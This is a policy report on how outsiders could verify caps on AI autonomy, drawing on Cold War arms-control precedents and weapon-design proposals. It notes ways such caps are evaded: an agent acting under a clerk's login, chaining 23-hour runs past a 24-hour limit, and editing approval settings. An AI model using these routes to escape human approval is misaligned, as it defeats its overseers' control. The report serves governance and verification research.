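# Making limits on AI autonomy checkable through training, deployment and hardware

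## What is a cap on AI autonomy, and why can outsiders not see whether it is kept?

An autonomy cap is a rule that limits what an AI system may do, or for how long, without a person's decision. The United States wrote a version into its weapons policy in 2012, and American and Chinese presidents have endorsed one twice since November 2024. Software companies apply the same idea when they make an assistant wait for a person's click before it sends a payment.

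A rule like this is easy to state but much harder to check from outside. A company can open its own software and see whether the program waits for the click, but a rival government or a treaty inspector normally has no such access, and the difference between a system that waits and one that carries on may be a single line in a settings file. Most proposals for checkable caps therefore limit a proxy, meaning a quantity or feature that is easier to observe than the behaviour that worries the parties. Examples are how much computation went into a model and what a data centre's network lets through. Proxies differ in how much of the original rule they preserve.

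### From a model to an agent

The AI systems in this report are built on models, which are essentially very large files of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights until its output improves. They then shape its behaviour with a shorter round of training called fine-tuning. Running the finished model is called inference. Engineers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and chip speed in FLOP per second. Ten thousand chips, each running at 10^15 FLOP per second, would take about 116 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A single answer from the finished model takes a few chips and usually a few seconds.

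By itself a model only turns an input into an output, usually text into more text. Everything else comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a loop. Suppose that a firm uses a model in its accounts department. In the plain version a clerk types a question about overdue invoices, the scaffold passes the question and the invoice list to the model, shows the clerk the answer, and stops. The other version uses the same weights, but the scaffold goes round a loop:

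1. The scaffold sends the model a goal (settle the overdue invoices), a list of available tools (read the mailbox, open the ledger, make a payment) and a record of everything so far.
2. The model produces text. If the text names a tool, the scaffold looks that tool up in its permissions.
3. Where the permissions call for approval, the scaffold stops and waits for a person. Otherwise it runs the tool at once.
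4. The scaffold adds the result to the record and goes back to the first step.
5. The loop ends when the model's text marks the job as finished, or when the count of rounds reaches a fixed limit.

A model running in a loop that lets it choose and carry out successive actions with tools is an agent. Three settings distinguish it from a question-answering service: the limit on rounds, the list of tools and the list of actions that need approval. If the firm sets the limit to one and empties the tool list, the agent becomes a question-answering service again. If the firm instead removes "make a payment" from the approval list, the agent can pay bills without a person approving them. Neither change requires retraining, and in every version the chips do the same kind of arithmetic on the same weights.

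Autonomy also varies within one system. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, treat it as a spectrum and break a weapon down into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but a person has picked the target. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets by itself with motion detectors, but its trigger, navigation and mobility are not autonomous. The accounts agent is also mixed if it reads mail freely but needs a clerk for payments. So a cap has to specify where a person comes in, and the caps governments have discussed do this in quite different ways.

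### Three kinds of cap

Some caps list particular actions and reserve them for people. The best-known example dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports in one sentence that both leaders affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Each government has only the other's word that it complies.

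A broader understanding followed on 19 November 2026, when Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency Xinhua, whose version appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Bessent's wording concerns the launch of major operations, while Xinhua's could cover every AI system in either country. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. Lonergan (2026),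 in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, also finds no verification or enforcement mechanism in the AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026.

Loose wording can defeat a cap even when both sides act in good faith. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University raised this problem before the September talks. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, he urges the US and Chinese governments to agree on one definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each could use the same words for different degrees of machine autonomy.

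Other caps limit how long a system may act, over what area, or how many systems may act at once. In *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the international lawyer Masoud Zamani discusses the elements of human control over autonomous weapons that states named to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, which include the ability to restrict a weapon's duration, geographical scope and scale of use. For software agents, the equivalent would be a maximum number of hours or agents per human decision. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests related limits for models in data centres, such as a cap on how much computation or text a model may use on a task.

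Clock time is a poor measure of how much work an agent can do, even though a limit in hours looks easy to check. An agent may finish in one hour what would take a skilled person two days. A fixed cap in hours therefore permits more work each time a new model is faster or more capable. Researchers often describe what a model can do by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

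Other caps apply to functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants human control over the "critical functions" of autonomous weapons, meaning selecting and attacking targets. A rule that AI systems may not carry out AI research without people in charge would be another such cap, but it would be harder to write. A missile launch happens at one moment, and a person can approve or refuse it. AI research consists of reading, writing code, running experiments and comparing results over weeks or months, and nearly all of those steps also occur in ordinary software work. The rule would have to specify which steps a person must approve.

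### What an outsider could see

This report compares the proposals using one test rule. Under it, no AI system may run longer than 24 hours, release a weapon, move money or start a training run without a person's approval. What an outsider can observe differs considerably between the parts of this rule.

Releasing a weapon usually leaves physical traces, and satellites or radar may detect a missile launch, but they do not show who or what decided on it. Even a weapon whose own computer has no access to the trigger could be fired by an automated system elsewhere, as Harack and colleagues note, though the weapon would have to stay in contact with that system. Payments are somewhat easier to check. Every bank transfer has a second party that keeps its own record, so an outsider with legal access to banks could reconstruct the payments. But the records would show whose credentials authorised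 a payment, and an agent that uses a clerk's login leaves the same entry as the clerk.

Training runs vary widely in size. Harack and colleagues estimate that the largest take tens of thousands of advanced chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of computing power, and its division between training and inference, among the things outsiders could verify today or soon. At the small end, someone can modify an openly available model on consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars. In both cases, electricity use does not show whether a person or an agent started the run, which an outsider would need to know to check the test rule.

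The 24-hour limit is the least visible part of the cap. Chips in a data centre work around the clock for many customers, so steady activity doesn't show how long any one agent has been running. A run also has no natural start or end. An agent could stop after 23 hours and leave notes on its progress, and a fresh copy could continue from them a minute later for another 23 hours. Whether that is one 46-hour run or two runs within the limit depends on how a run is defined, and the evidence for either reading is in the scaffold's files.

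A person can approve a system's actions without giving them much thought. An American delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, observed that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike the system recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". An inspector with a complete log of approvals would still not know whether anyone had thought about them.

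Better instruments solve only part of the problem. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considered tamper-detecting meters that report how much power chips draw and how much data passes between them, and concluded that such meters cannot verify anything inside the computation. Harack and colleagues add that different types of workload are very difficult to tell apart by their hardware usage, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Seeing the computation would sometimes not be enough either, because a model that searches a program for security flaws may produce the same output for the program's owner and for an attacker.

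### Proving that something does not happen

In arms control, the party that shows its compliance is called the prover and the party that checks is called the verifier. Two governments under the same treaty usually play both roles. As Harack and colleagues explain, a state can easily prove that it has some AI capability by using it in front of witnesses, but a state that claims not to have it must persuade others that no hidden team or machine contradicts the claim. An autonomy cap is hard to verify for the same reason, because the prover must show that no agent exceeds it. Even if a prover shows inspectors a thousand agents that all stop and wait for a person, the inspectors will not know whether it has another that doesn't.

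Verifiers can narrow the gap by checking the prover's declarations for inconsistencies and omissions, and by accounting for the finite supply of chips. If a country has a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 950,000, then at most 50,000 remain for anything secret, unless the country also makes chips in secret. That limit is a serious obstacle to an enormous secret training run, but it does much less to enforce an autonomy cap. Fifty thousand chips would fill nearly 700 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and companies already run models on single racks of that size. Harack and colleagues warn that even a relatively small amount of AI use may be enough for a dangerous act such as making a biological or cyber weapon, so a verifier would have to examine a large share of all use.

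Outsiders could answer many of these questions from the scaffold's own records, which list each step of the loop and each approval. But provers have reasons to withhold these records, because they may also contain trade secrets, customers' letters or military plans. A government that opened them to a rival would reveal far more than whether it had complied. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff.

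Two technical devices are meant to help outsiders check whether a cap is kept. A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint of a record, handed over early so that the record cannot later be changed unnoticed. The accounts firm might send a verifier a fingerprint of each day's agent log, a short string that discloses nothing about the log. Months later, the verifier picks a day and a trusted facility checks that the log still matches its fingerprint. The verifier learns whether the payments had approvals without reading the rest of the log. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about the software or model it is running. It depends on a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is any function built into or around AI chips that reports or restricts their use. Neither device detects machines outside the scheme, and a firm that keeps no log of an agent has nothing to commit to.

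### How a proxy can fail

Speed limits illustrate fairly well what happens when an authority replaces a rule about behaviour with a rule about equipment. Suppose a transport ministry cannot put a camera on every street, so it orders car makers to fit a limiter that keeps engines below 4,000 revolutions a minute. In top gear, that is 120 km/h, the motorway limit. Inspectors can then test the limiter in a garage without following drivers.

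A driver who passes a school at 90 km/h breaks the law, but the limiter doesn't cut in because her engine stays below the ceiling on revolutions. This is a missed violation, meaning a breach that the proxy doesn't catch. Another driver is towing a caravan up a mountain pass in low gear at 40 km/h, well within the speed limit, but the limiter prevents his engine from reaching the 5,000 revolutions he needs. This is excess restriction, which is when the proxy forbids a permitted activity. The ministry can reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. If it lowers the ceiling to 2,000 revolutions, fewer people will speed, but far fewer will be able to tow a caravan over the pass.

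Suppose a ministry limits the speed of cars by ordering limiters that cap engines at 4,000 revolutions per minute. Car makers then change their gearboxes, and after ten years 4,000 revolutions in top gear produce 160 km/h. Every limiter still works as ordered, but its connection with speed has weakened. This weakening is called drift. A limit on training computation can drift in the same way, because better algorithms get more capability out of each FLOP.

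The last measure is breakout time, which is how long a party needs to go from compliance to the forbidden behaviour. For the car it is perhaps an hour with a mechanic, so a yearly inspection proves little about the other 364 days. Nuclear inspectors also consider how long a state would need to build a weapon when deciding how often to inspect. If the proxy is a ceiling on training computation, breakout with a very large model may take months, as in the 116-day example above, but if the proxy is the approval list in a scaffold, breakout takes only as long as editing a file.

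### What the Oxford report judged verifiable

Harack and colleagues reached verdicts on several types of agreement, most of them unrelated to autonomy. They started from deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many data centres with little loss, that algorithms will improve fast, that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work.

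| Example of an agreement | Verifiable if implemented today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
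| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limitation in the first two rows is that the state sending knowledge or chips must accept the risk that the recipient misuses them. An autonomy cap falls under the last two rows. The test rule's clause on weapons belongs to the bottom row, where Harack and colleagues see little prospect of much improvement because nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy counter it. The other clauses depend mostly on data centres, where the verdict changes from no to yes.

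Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a small number of key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work, provided that the leading states want it. Other specialists are less confident. When the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for hardware-based verification between rival states, the optimists estimated two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the pessimists thought it impossible.

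Agents pose a further problem, which Harack and colleagues call underexplored. In their main scheme, hardware commits to the inputs and outputs of computations so that a neutral data centre can later test the records against the rules. They concede that this scheme cannot by itself verify computations that involve external tools such as the internet, since a model with such tools can move information in and out. They call the resulting difficulties "potentially unresolvable". The accounts agent has this problem. Its weights run inside the data centre, but the mailbox and the bank are elsewhere, so a verifier who could confirm every word the model received and produced would still need the bank's records to know where the money went.

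## How have arms treaties made hidden limits observable?

In the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators had much the same problem as someone verifying limits on an AI agent. They wanted to limit things that satellites couldn't photograph, such as the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone, and neither government would let the other's inspectors look inside. They usually limited something visible as a proxy, with mixed results.

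### Judging a missile by its tests

SALT II (the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, signed in 1979) capped US and Soviet long-range missile launchers and bombers. The US Senate never approved it, but each government said it would keep to the limits as long as the other did. Both sides worried most about missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, because one such missile could destroy several enemy silos. Satellites could find a silo but could not show whether the missile inside carried one warhead or ten.

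The negotiators therefore classified missiles by their test record. If a type had ever flown with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if its owner had also tested it with one. Likewise, once one silo had held or fired a multiple-warhead missile, every silo of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, every launcher counted regardless of which missile it held. Each side could have at most 820 land-based multiple-warhead launchers.

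The rule relied on the fact that military planners will not depend on a warhead-releasing mechanism that has never been flight-tested. Test flights are also hard to hide, because the other side can track them by radar and pick up the measurements a missile radios back to its engineers. SALT II therefore barred both sides from encrypting those signals where encryption would impede verification. The negotiators also anticipated that a missile could rehearse releasing ten warheads while releasing only three, so every release manoeuvre counted towards the type's limit, whether or not a warhead came off.

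The main drawback was excess restriction, since a missile with one warhead took up a place in the quota if its type had once flown with several. The quota also failed to reflect some of the danger, because a launcher took up one place whether its missile type had flown with four warheads, like the Soviet RS-16, or ten, like the RS-20. A separate clause limited each type to the largest number of warheads it had carried in tests, but that could be far above normal practice. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven warheads but carried no more than three in service, so the United States also promised to stay at three. To slow changes in missile design, the treaty allowed each side only one new type of land-based missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed by more than five percent from earlier ones, which made it hard to pass off a new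 design as an old one.

Bombers needed another approach, because a B-52 that can launch long-range cruise missiles looks much like one that can't. The negotiators agreed to change the aircraft to make such differences visible. SALT II required "functionally related observable differences", meaning features that satellites could see and that indicated whether a plane could perform a given mission. The Soviet Union promised to alter thirty-one Myasishchev tankers in this way so that nobody would mistake them for bombers. For existing heavy bombers, the parties accepted a weaker standard that allowed any external difference. The US Air Force put a rounded fairing on the wing roots of its B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles. The fairing only marked those planes and could not stop anyone from secretly refitting an unmarked one in a hangar.

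### Giving up conventional missiles along with nuclear ones

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987 to remove land-based missiles that could hit European and Soviet cities within minutes. These missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, which nobody can tell apart from a distance, and the two governments gave up both kinds. The treaty bans every ground-launched missile that delivers a weapon and has a range between 500 and 5,500 km (Reagan Library, 1987). As in SALT II, one test could settle the status of a whole type of missile.

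A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling. If the ceiling is 400 missiles and an inspector finds 380, she has learned little about whether the other side has hidden another fifty. Under a ban, a photograph of a single missile proves a breach. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, including their production and flight tests, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

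The Soviet Union kept the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose first stage matched that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors told the two apart with neutron detectors, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

Both governments could still put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The treaty also defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in a test. A missile that once flew 5,600 km, just above the banned range, would therefore escape the ban even if its crews later aimed it at a city 2,000 km away.

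The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which is hard to judge from outside. Every year from 2014 to 2018, the US State Department concluded that Russia had broken the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. It withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

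### A ceiling on radar power and antenna size

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against missiles, because a country that could shoot down a weakened counter-attack might be tempted to strike first. Article III, which the National Academies reprint, allowed a hundred interceptors at a missile field and another hundred around the capital. Factories can build interceptors fairly quickly, but the large radars that guide them take years to build and stand in plain view. A satellite photograph does not show what a radar is for, however, because the same installation might guide interceptors, warn of an attack or track objects in orbit.

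The parties limited what such a radar could do. In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany the treaty, they agreed not to deploy large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, beyond a set "potential":

potential = mean emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres) ≤ 3,000,000

The treaty limit applies to a radar's power multiplied by its antenna area, and is set at 3 million watt-square-metres. A radar that emits 100 kilowatts through a 30-square-metre antenna is exactly at the limit, as is one that emits 30 kilowatts through 100 square metres. Limiting this product makes sense because it largely determines how much sky a radar can search in a given time. An outsider can measure the antenna in a photograph and estimate the power from the signal.

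Two of the limit's exceptions depended on a radar's purpose. Either side could exceed three million if the radar tracked objects in space or helped to verify treaties, so the two sides again had to judge what a radar was for, which the limit was meant to avoid. In 1983 American satellites found a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for space tracking, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

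Air-defence missiles raised a similar problem, since a missile built to hit aircraft might also hit warheads. According to the State Department, the treaty prohibited converting or testing such systems for missile defence. The American delegation then listed tests it would consider forbidden, including firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile and sending one to an altitude unsuited to intercepting aircraft.

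Radar physics does not change, so the radar limit of three million meant nearly the same in 2002, when the United States withdrew from the treaty, as in 1972. But for missile defences that worked on other physical principles, the parties agreed only to discuss limits if someone developed one.

### One warhead per bomber

By 2010, when Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's missile bases, and the negotiators needed fewer substitutes for counting warheads directly. Under the *New START Treaty*, each side counted the warheads on its deployed missiles, and visiting inspectors could check the declared numbers. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

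This method did not suit bombers. Crews load their nuclear weapons from storage, and American bombers had not stood on alert with nuclear weapons aboard since 1991, so counting the weapons aboard on an ordinary day would have given zero. Counting capacity would have given as many as twenty per aircraft, the number of long-range cruise missiles that SALT II had allowed on a single B-52. The parties instead agreed to count one warhead for each deployed bomber.

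This rule counted sixty bombers as sixty warheads, although at twenty each they could carry 1,200. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* argued that the treaty would therefore not necessarily reduce deployed warheads, despite the advertised cut of a third. Defenders of the rule reply that bombers take hours to reach their targets and make poor weapons for a surprise attack. Both points are fair. The rule was easy to check and restricted nothing that the parties wanted to keep, but it was a very poor measure of bomber warheads.

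New START also had a version of SALT II's observable differences. Nuclear and conventional bombers of the same type had to be distinguishable, and they could not share an air base unless the parties agreed. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### Missiles aimed at the ocean

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin directly limited something hidden, the targets of their strategic missiles. The *Moscow Declaration*, in the Public Papers of the Presidents, announced that by 30 May the two countries would no longer aim these missiles at each other. A missile's target is a set of coordinates in its guidance computer. The United States removed the coordinates from its Trident and Peacekeeper missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The older Minuteman III needed a target to keep its guidance system aligned, so technicians set it to points in the open ocean.

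When reporters asked about verification on the day de-targeting was announced, the official in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994) said that there would be no verification measures and that the subject "didn't really come up" with the Russians. He also conceded that crews could restore the targets within minutes. A year later, the commander of Russia's missile forces said the same about his own weapons in an American television interview, cited in Waller's *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (1997). Even inspections would have proved little, because crews could have changed the coordinates soon after inspectors read them.

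The pledge still had some value. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* reported that the new settings made an accidental nuclear war less likely, although outsiders could not confirm them. A missile launched by mistake would now land in the sea. Verification hardly mattered for this purpose, because each government was protected by its own missiles' settings and had little reason to cheat.

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

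### The cut-off in a GPS receiver

Export rules have produced a limit that works without inspectors. For many years the United States treated a GPS receiver as a munition if it could work above 60,000 feet (about 18 km) at speeds of 1,000 knots (about 1,850 km/h) or more. A seller cannot know whether a customer will put a receiver in a car or in a ballistic missile, but ballistic missiles fly high and fast, and hardly any civilian users do. Manufacturers therefore programmed consumer receivers to stop reporting a position beyond those limits, and anyone can test this by feeding a receiver simulated satellite signals.

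The cut-off does nothing about cruise missiles or drones, which can fly their whole route low and slow. It also affects some harmless users. The rule concerned height and speed together, but some manufacturers applied the height limit alone, so hobbyists' weather-balloon trackers stopped working at 18 km. The limit has also weakened over time, because receivers calculate their position in software and programmers have published code without the cut-off. It now mainly deters people who want to buy a finished part and lack the skill to make one.

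### How the conversions compare

The ratings below are judgements from the treaty texts and from what happened afterwards.

| Case | Missed violations | Excess restriction | Drift | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, multiple-warhead missiles | Few, though the quota ignored the number of warheads per missile | High: one-warhead missiles of a tested type counted in full | Low, thanks to the five-percent rule | Years of visible tests |
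| SALT II, cruise-missile bombers | Some: secret refits | Low | Low | Weeks or months |
| INF | Many at sea and in the air, few on land while inspections lasted | High: conventional missiles banned too | Moderate | Years for a new missile |
| ABM, large radars | Some, through the space-tracking exception | Moderate | Low for radars, high for new kinds of defence | Years of visible building |
| New START, bombers | High: up to nineteen warheads per plane uncounted | Almost none | Low | Hours or days to load weapons |
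| 1994 de-targeting | Total: no breach was detectable | None | None | Minutes |
| GPS cut-off | Many: low, slow missiles and drones | Low, mostly balloonists | High | Almost none for a state |

Breakout times were long for limits on things that a country has to build or test in the open. Where the limit was only a setting, as with targets and GPS receivers, a skilled technician could undo it almost at once. Limits with little excess restriction usually left many violations undetected. The SALT II bomber rule did better on both measures because the parties were willing to alter their own aircraft to make it work.

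### Why some technologies resist inspection

The tradeoff between transparency and security that Harack and colleagues describe for AI has a longer history in work on weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who point out that access which proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. If one side must see more to catch cheating in time than the other can safely show, no agreement is possible, even if both sincerely want a limit. SALT II's negotiators avoided this problem by limiting things that the other side's satellites and listening posts could already detect.

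Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined which technologies leave room for such a bargain. One property that they consider is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When that is hard, the verifier has to see more. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. When integration is high, each visit exposes more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe applied the two measures to 24 weapons technologies:

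| | Few uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: several ways to verify, and agreements are easiest | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on national intelligence or limited access |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and weapons in space: agreements almost never emerge |

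They call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, borrows their example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. To rule out biological agents, an inspector has to look closely at a factory full of legitimate trade secrets. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, places large AI computing clusters somewhere between fermenters and missile silos. The clusters are big and draw a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve scientists, paying customers and intelligence agencies.

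A cap on agents is harder to verify than a limit on large clusters. Vaynman and Volpe count how quickly a technology can be converted as part of its distinguishability, and someone can convert the accounts agent as quickly as they can edit its approval list. The evidence that the agent complies is also kept among the company's private records. On both measures, capped agents fall in the dead zone.

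### When better monitoring reveals more secrets

Vaynman warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that more effective monitoring can undermine cooperation under some conditions. New sensors and analysis may therefore not ease the tradeoff, even if they let a verifier learn more from less access. Daley applies Vaynman's warning to AI, using a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Chip operators would produce tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories.

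Daley argues that a series of such records, each of which looks harmless alone, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. An adversary could combine the records with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. It could also store them and analyse them again with better AI, so the prover has to consider tools that don't exist yet.

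Daley expects a spiral that begins when the prover restricts its data for fear of what they may reveal. The verifier is then less sure of compliance and asks for more access, while politicians who oppose the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard. That standard needs more intrusive monitoring, which increases the prover's original fear.

Daley's remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability. The signal that shows compliance must be technically separable from everything else, and the prover must be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would test how much information leaks when a verifier makes repeated queries or combines the answers with other data. Daley admits nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state. The research he cites measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks.

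The commitments described earlier are only a small step in this direction, because someone both sides trust still has to open the log for the chosen day, and that log also contains the secrets.

Even with perfect filtering, the parties would have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley's example is the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could say how often an earthquake might be mistaken for an explosion, but not how many missed explosions a government should tolerate. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

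### What carries over to software

Some critics think the precedents do not apply to AI at all. Help Net Security argues that treaties worked because inspectors could measure a physical signal, and that a model's weights and code give no comparable one. A critique from the National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" verification to AI, which it regards as a general-purpose capability. The physical-signal argument overstates the difference. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried either, so the SALT II negotiators relied on flight tests, which a builder could not skip and a rival could watch. Whether this method works for AI depends on whether anyone can find a step in building an agent that is similarly unavoidable and observable.

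If two governments applied the SALT II rule to the 24-hour clause of the test rule, then once any copy of a model had run for more than 24 hours without a person's approval, all its copies would count as uncapped agents. A developer could do that run in its own building, with no flight path or radio signal for a rival to follow. The rule would also cover far too many copies. Companies already sell their leading models as agents, so nearly every important model might soon count, including copies that only answer customers' questions.

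Counting copies of a model would not help much, because a company can duplicate a file of weights in minutes, while a missile has to be built in a factory. A complete ban like the INF Treaty's would rule out all long-running agents, including harmless ones. Washington and Moscow could give up their conventional land-based missiles because they had ships and aircraft for the same targets, but a software company that relies on long-running agents has no obvious replacement for them.

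A ceiling on training computation partly resembles the radar limit, since both restrict the capacity of a large, visible machine. But while physics fixes how much sky a radar of a given size and power can search, a given amount of training computation produces more capable models as algorithms improve. Daley adds that models can gain abilities by using more computation while they answer, without a new training run. He still defends monitoring training computation in the near term, mainly because a large run leaves evidence before the model is finished.

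The observable difference is the treaty idea that transfers best to AI. Governments could agree to run certain agents only on machines that lack the means to break the cap, for example in a separate building with no line to a bank or a weapons network. New START similarly kept nuclear and conventional bombers at separate bases. Monitoring devices on chips or network cables could serve as markers, as the fairing did on the B-52, although inspectors would have to go inside the building to see them. The markers would show only what the marked machines are for, so the parties would also need some way to look for unmarked ones.

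Daley describes another limit to the analogy. Some nuclear treaties rested on rough parity and on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A country that expects a lasting lead in AI has little reason to accept monitoring that would give its rivals warning, and no verification method can change that.

Of these precedents, the 1994 de-targeting pledge is closest to the promise to keep a person in charge of launches, because technicians can change an approval setting about as quickly as they could change a target. Like de-targeting, the rule can still protect a government from its own accidents without any inspection. It reassures a rival much less, because the rival cannot tell whether the setting is still in place. To reassure a rival more, the approval step would have to be built into the machine, for instance in an armed drone whose firing circuit visibly cannot close without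 a person.

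## Can a weapon be built so that outsiders can confirm a person must fire it?

The weapon clause of the test rule forbids any AI system to release a weapon without a person's approval. Suppose two governments agree to it, and one sends an inspector to examine the other's armed drones. Each drone has a camera, a flight computer, a radio and two missiles on racks. If the only wire to the racks comes from the radio, the flight computer cannot fire the missiles. If the flight computer has its own wire to the racks, its software determines whether a person must approve a launch. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that making such a weapon fully autonomous could then be as simple as throwing a switch in the code.

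Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots. They point out that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be far easier to check than a ban on only those that can fire without a person, since inspectors could see that a vehicle has weapons but no room for people. But around 40 countries already had armed drones when Altmann wrote *Verification Is Possible* (2024), and he did not expect them to give the drones up any time soon. So inspectors have to distinguish weapons that need a person to fire them from weapons that don't, even though the two may look identical.

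Harack and colleagues examined four ways a government could show outsiders that a person must fire a weapon. The government could show that the AI cannot reach the trigger, that a drone has too little computing power to fight alone, or that the drone carries an approved model. Failing that, the government could show after an attack that a person had ordered it.

### Tracing the wire to the trigger

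To confirm that the AI can't fire, a neutral expert would study the drone's hardware design, trace every connection to the weapon racks and probably test a real drone. Someone would have to repeat the check for every drone of that type. The expert would also learn a lot about the radio, the sensors and the airframe's weak points, which the agreement doesn't cover. Harack and colleagues doubt that states would accept this. They suggest adapting instruments that physicists have proposed for checking nuclear warheads without revealing their design, but nobody has done this for drones.

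Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to show inspectors less of a weapon. He divides the weapon into subsystems. The few that matter, such as weapon release, become "verification zones", whose code and wiring the inspector may examine. The rest, such as fuel management or the operating system, become "quarantine zones", which stay closed, and the inspector assumes they contain AI. The inspector then traces where the weapon-release subsystem gets its orders, and the weapon fails the inspection if any order can come from a quarantine zone.

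Mittelsteadt would put a checkpoint between the zones, a short piece of software that lets through only certain instructions from certain sources. It might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but block that AI from sending the order to fire. An inspector could read a program this short, but could hardly read all the code in a modern drone. But existing weapons mix their subsystems together, so Mittelsteadt expects engineers would have to introduce the design gradually, in new models. The checkpoint may also slow the weapon down, and anyone who has seen its code knows more about how to attack it.

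A later software update could rewrite a checkpoint that exists only in code. If the separation is physical, cheating requires adding a wire, which a repeat inspection, a whistleblower or a captured drone might reveal. The remote command mentioned earlier is a more difficult loophole, because the order to fire may come from a program on the officer's console. The inspector would therefore have to check the ground station too, repeatedly.

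Even so, the wiring rule limits how far automated weapons can roam, because an enemy can jam the signal they need to fire.

### Too little computing power to act alone
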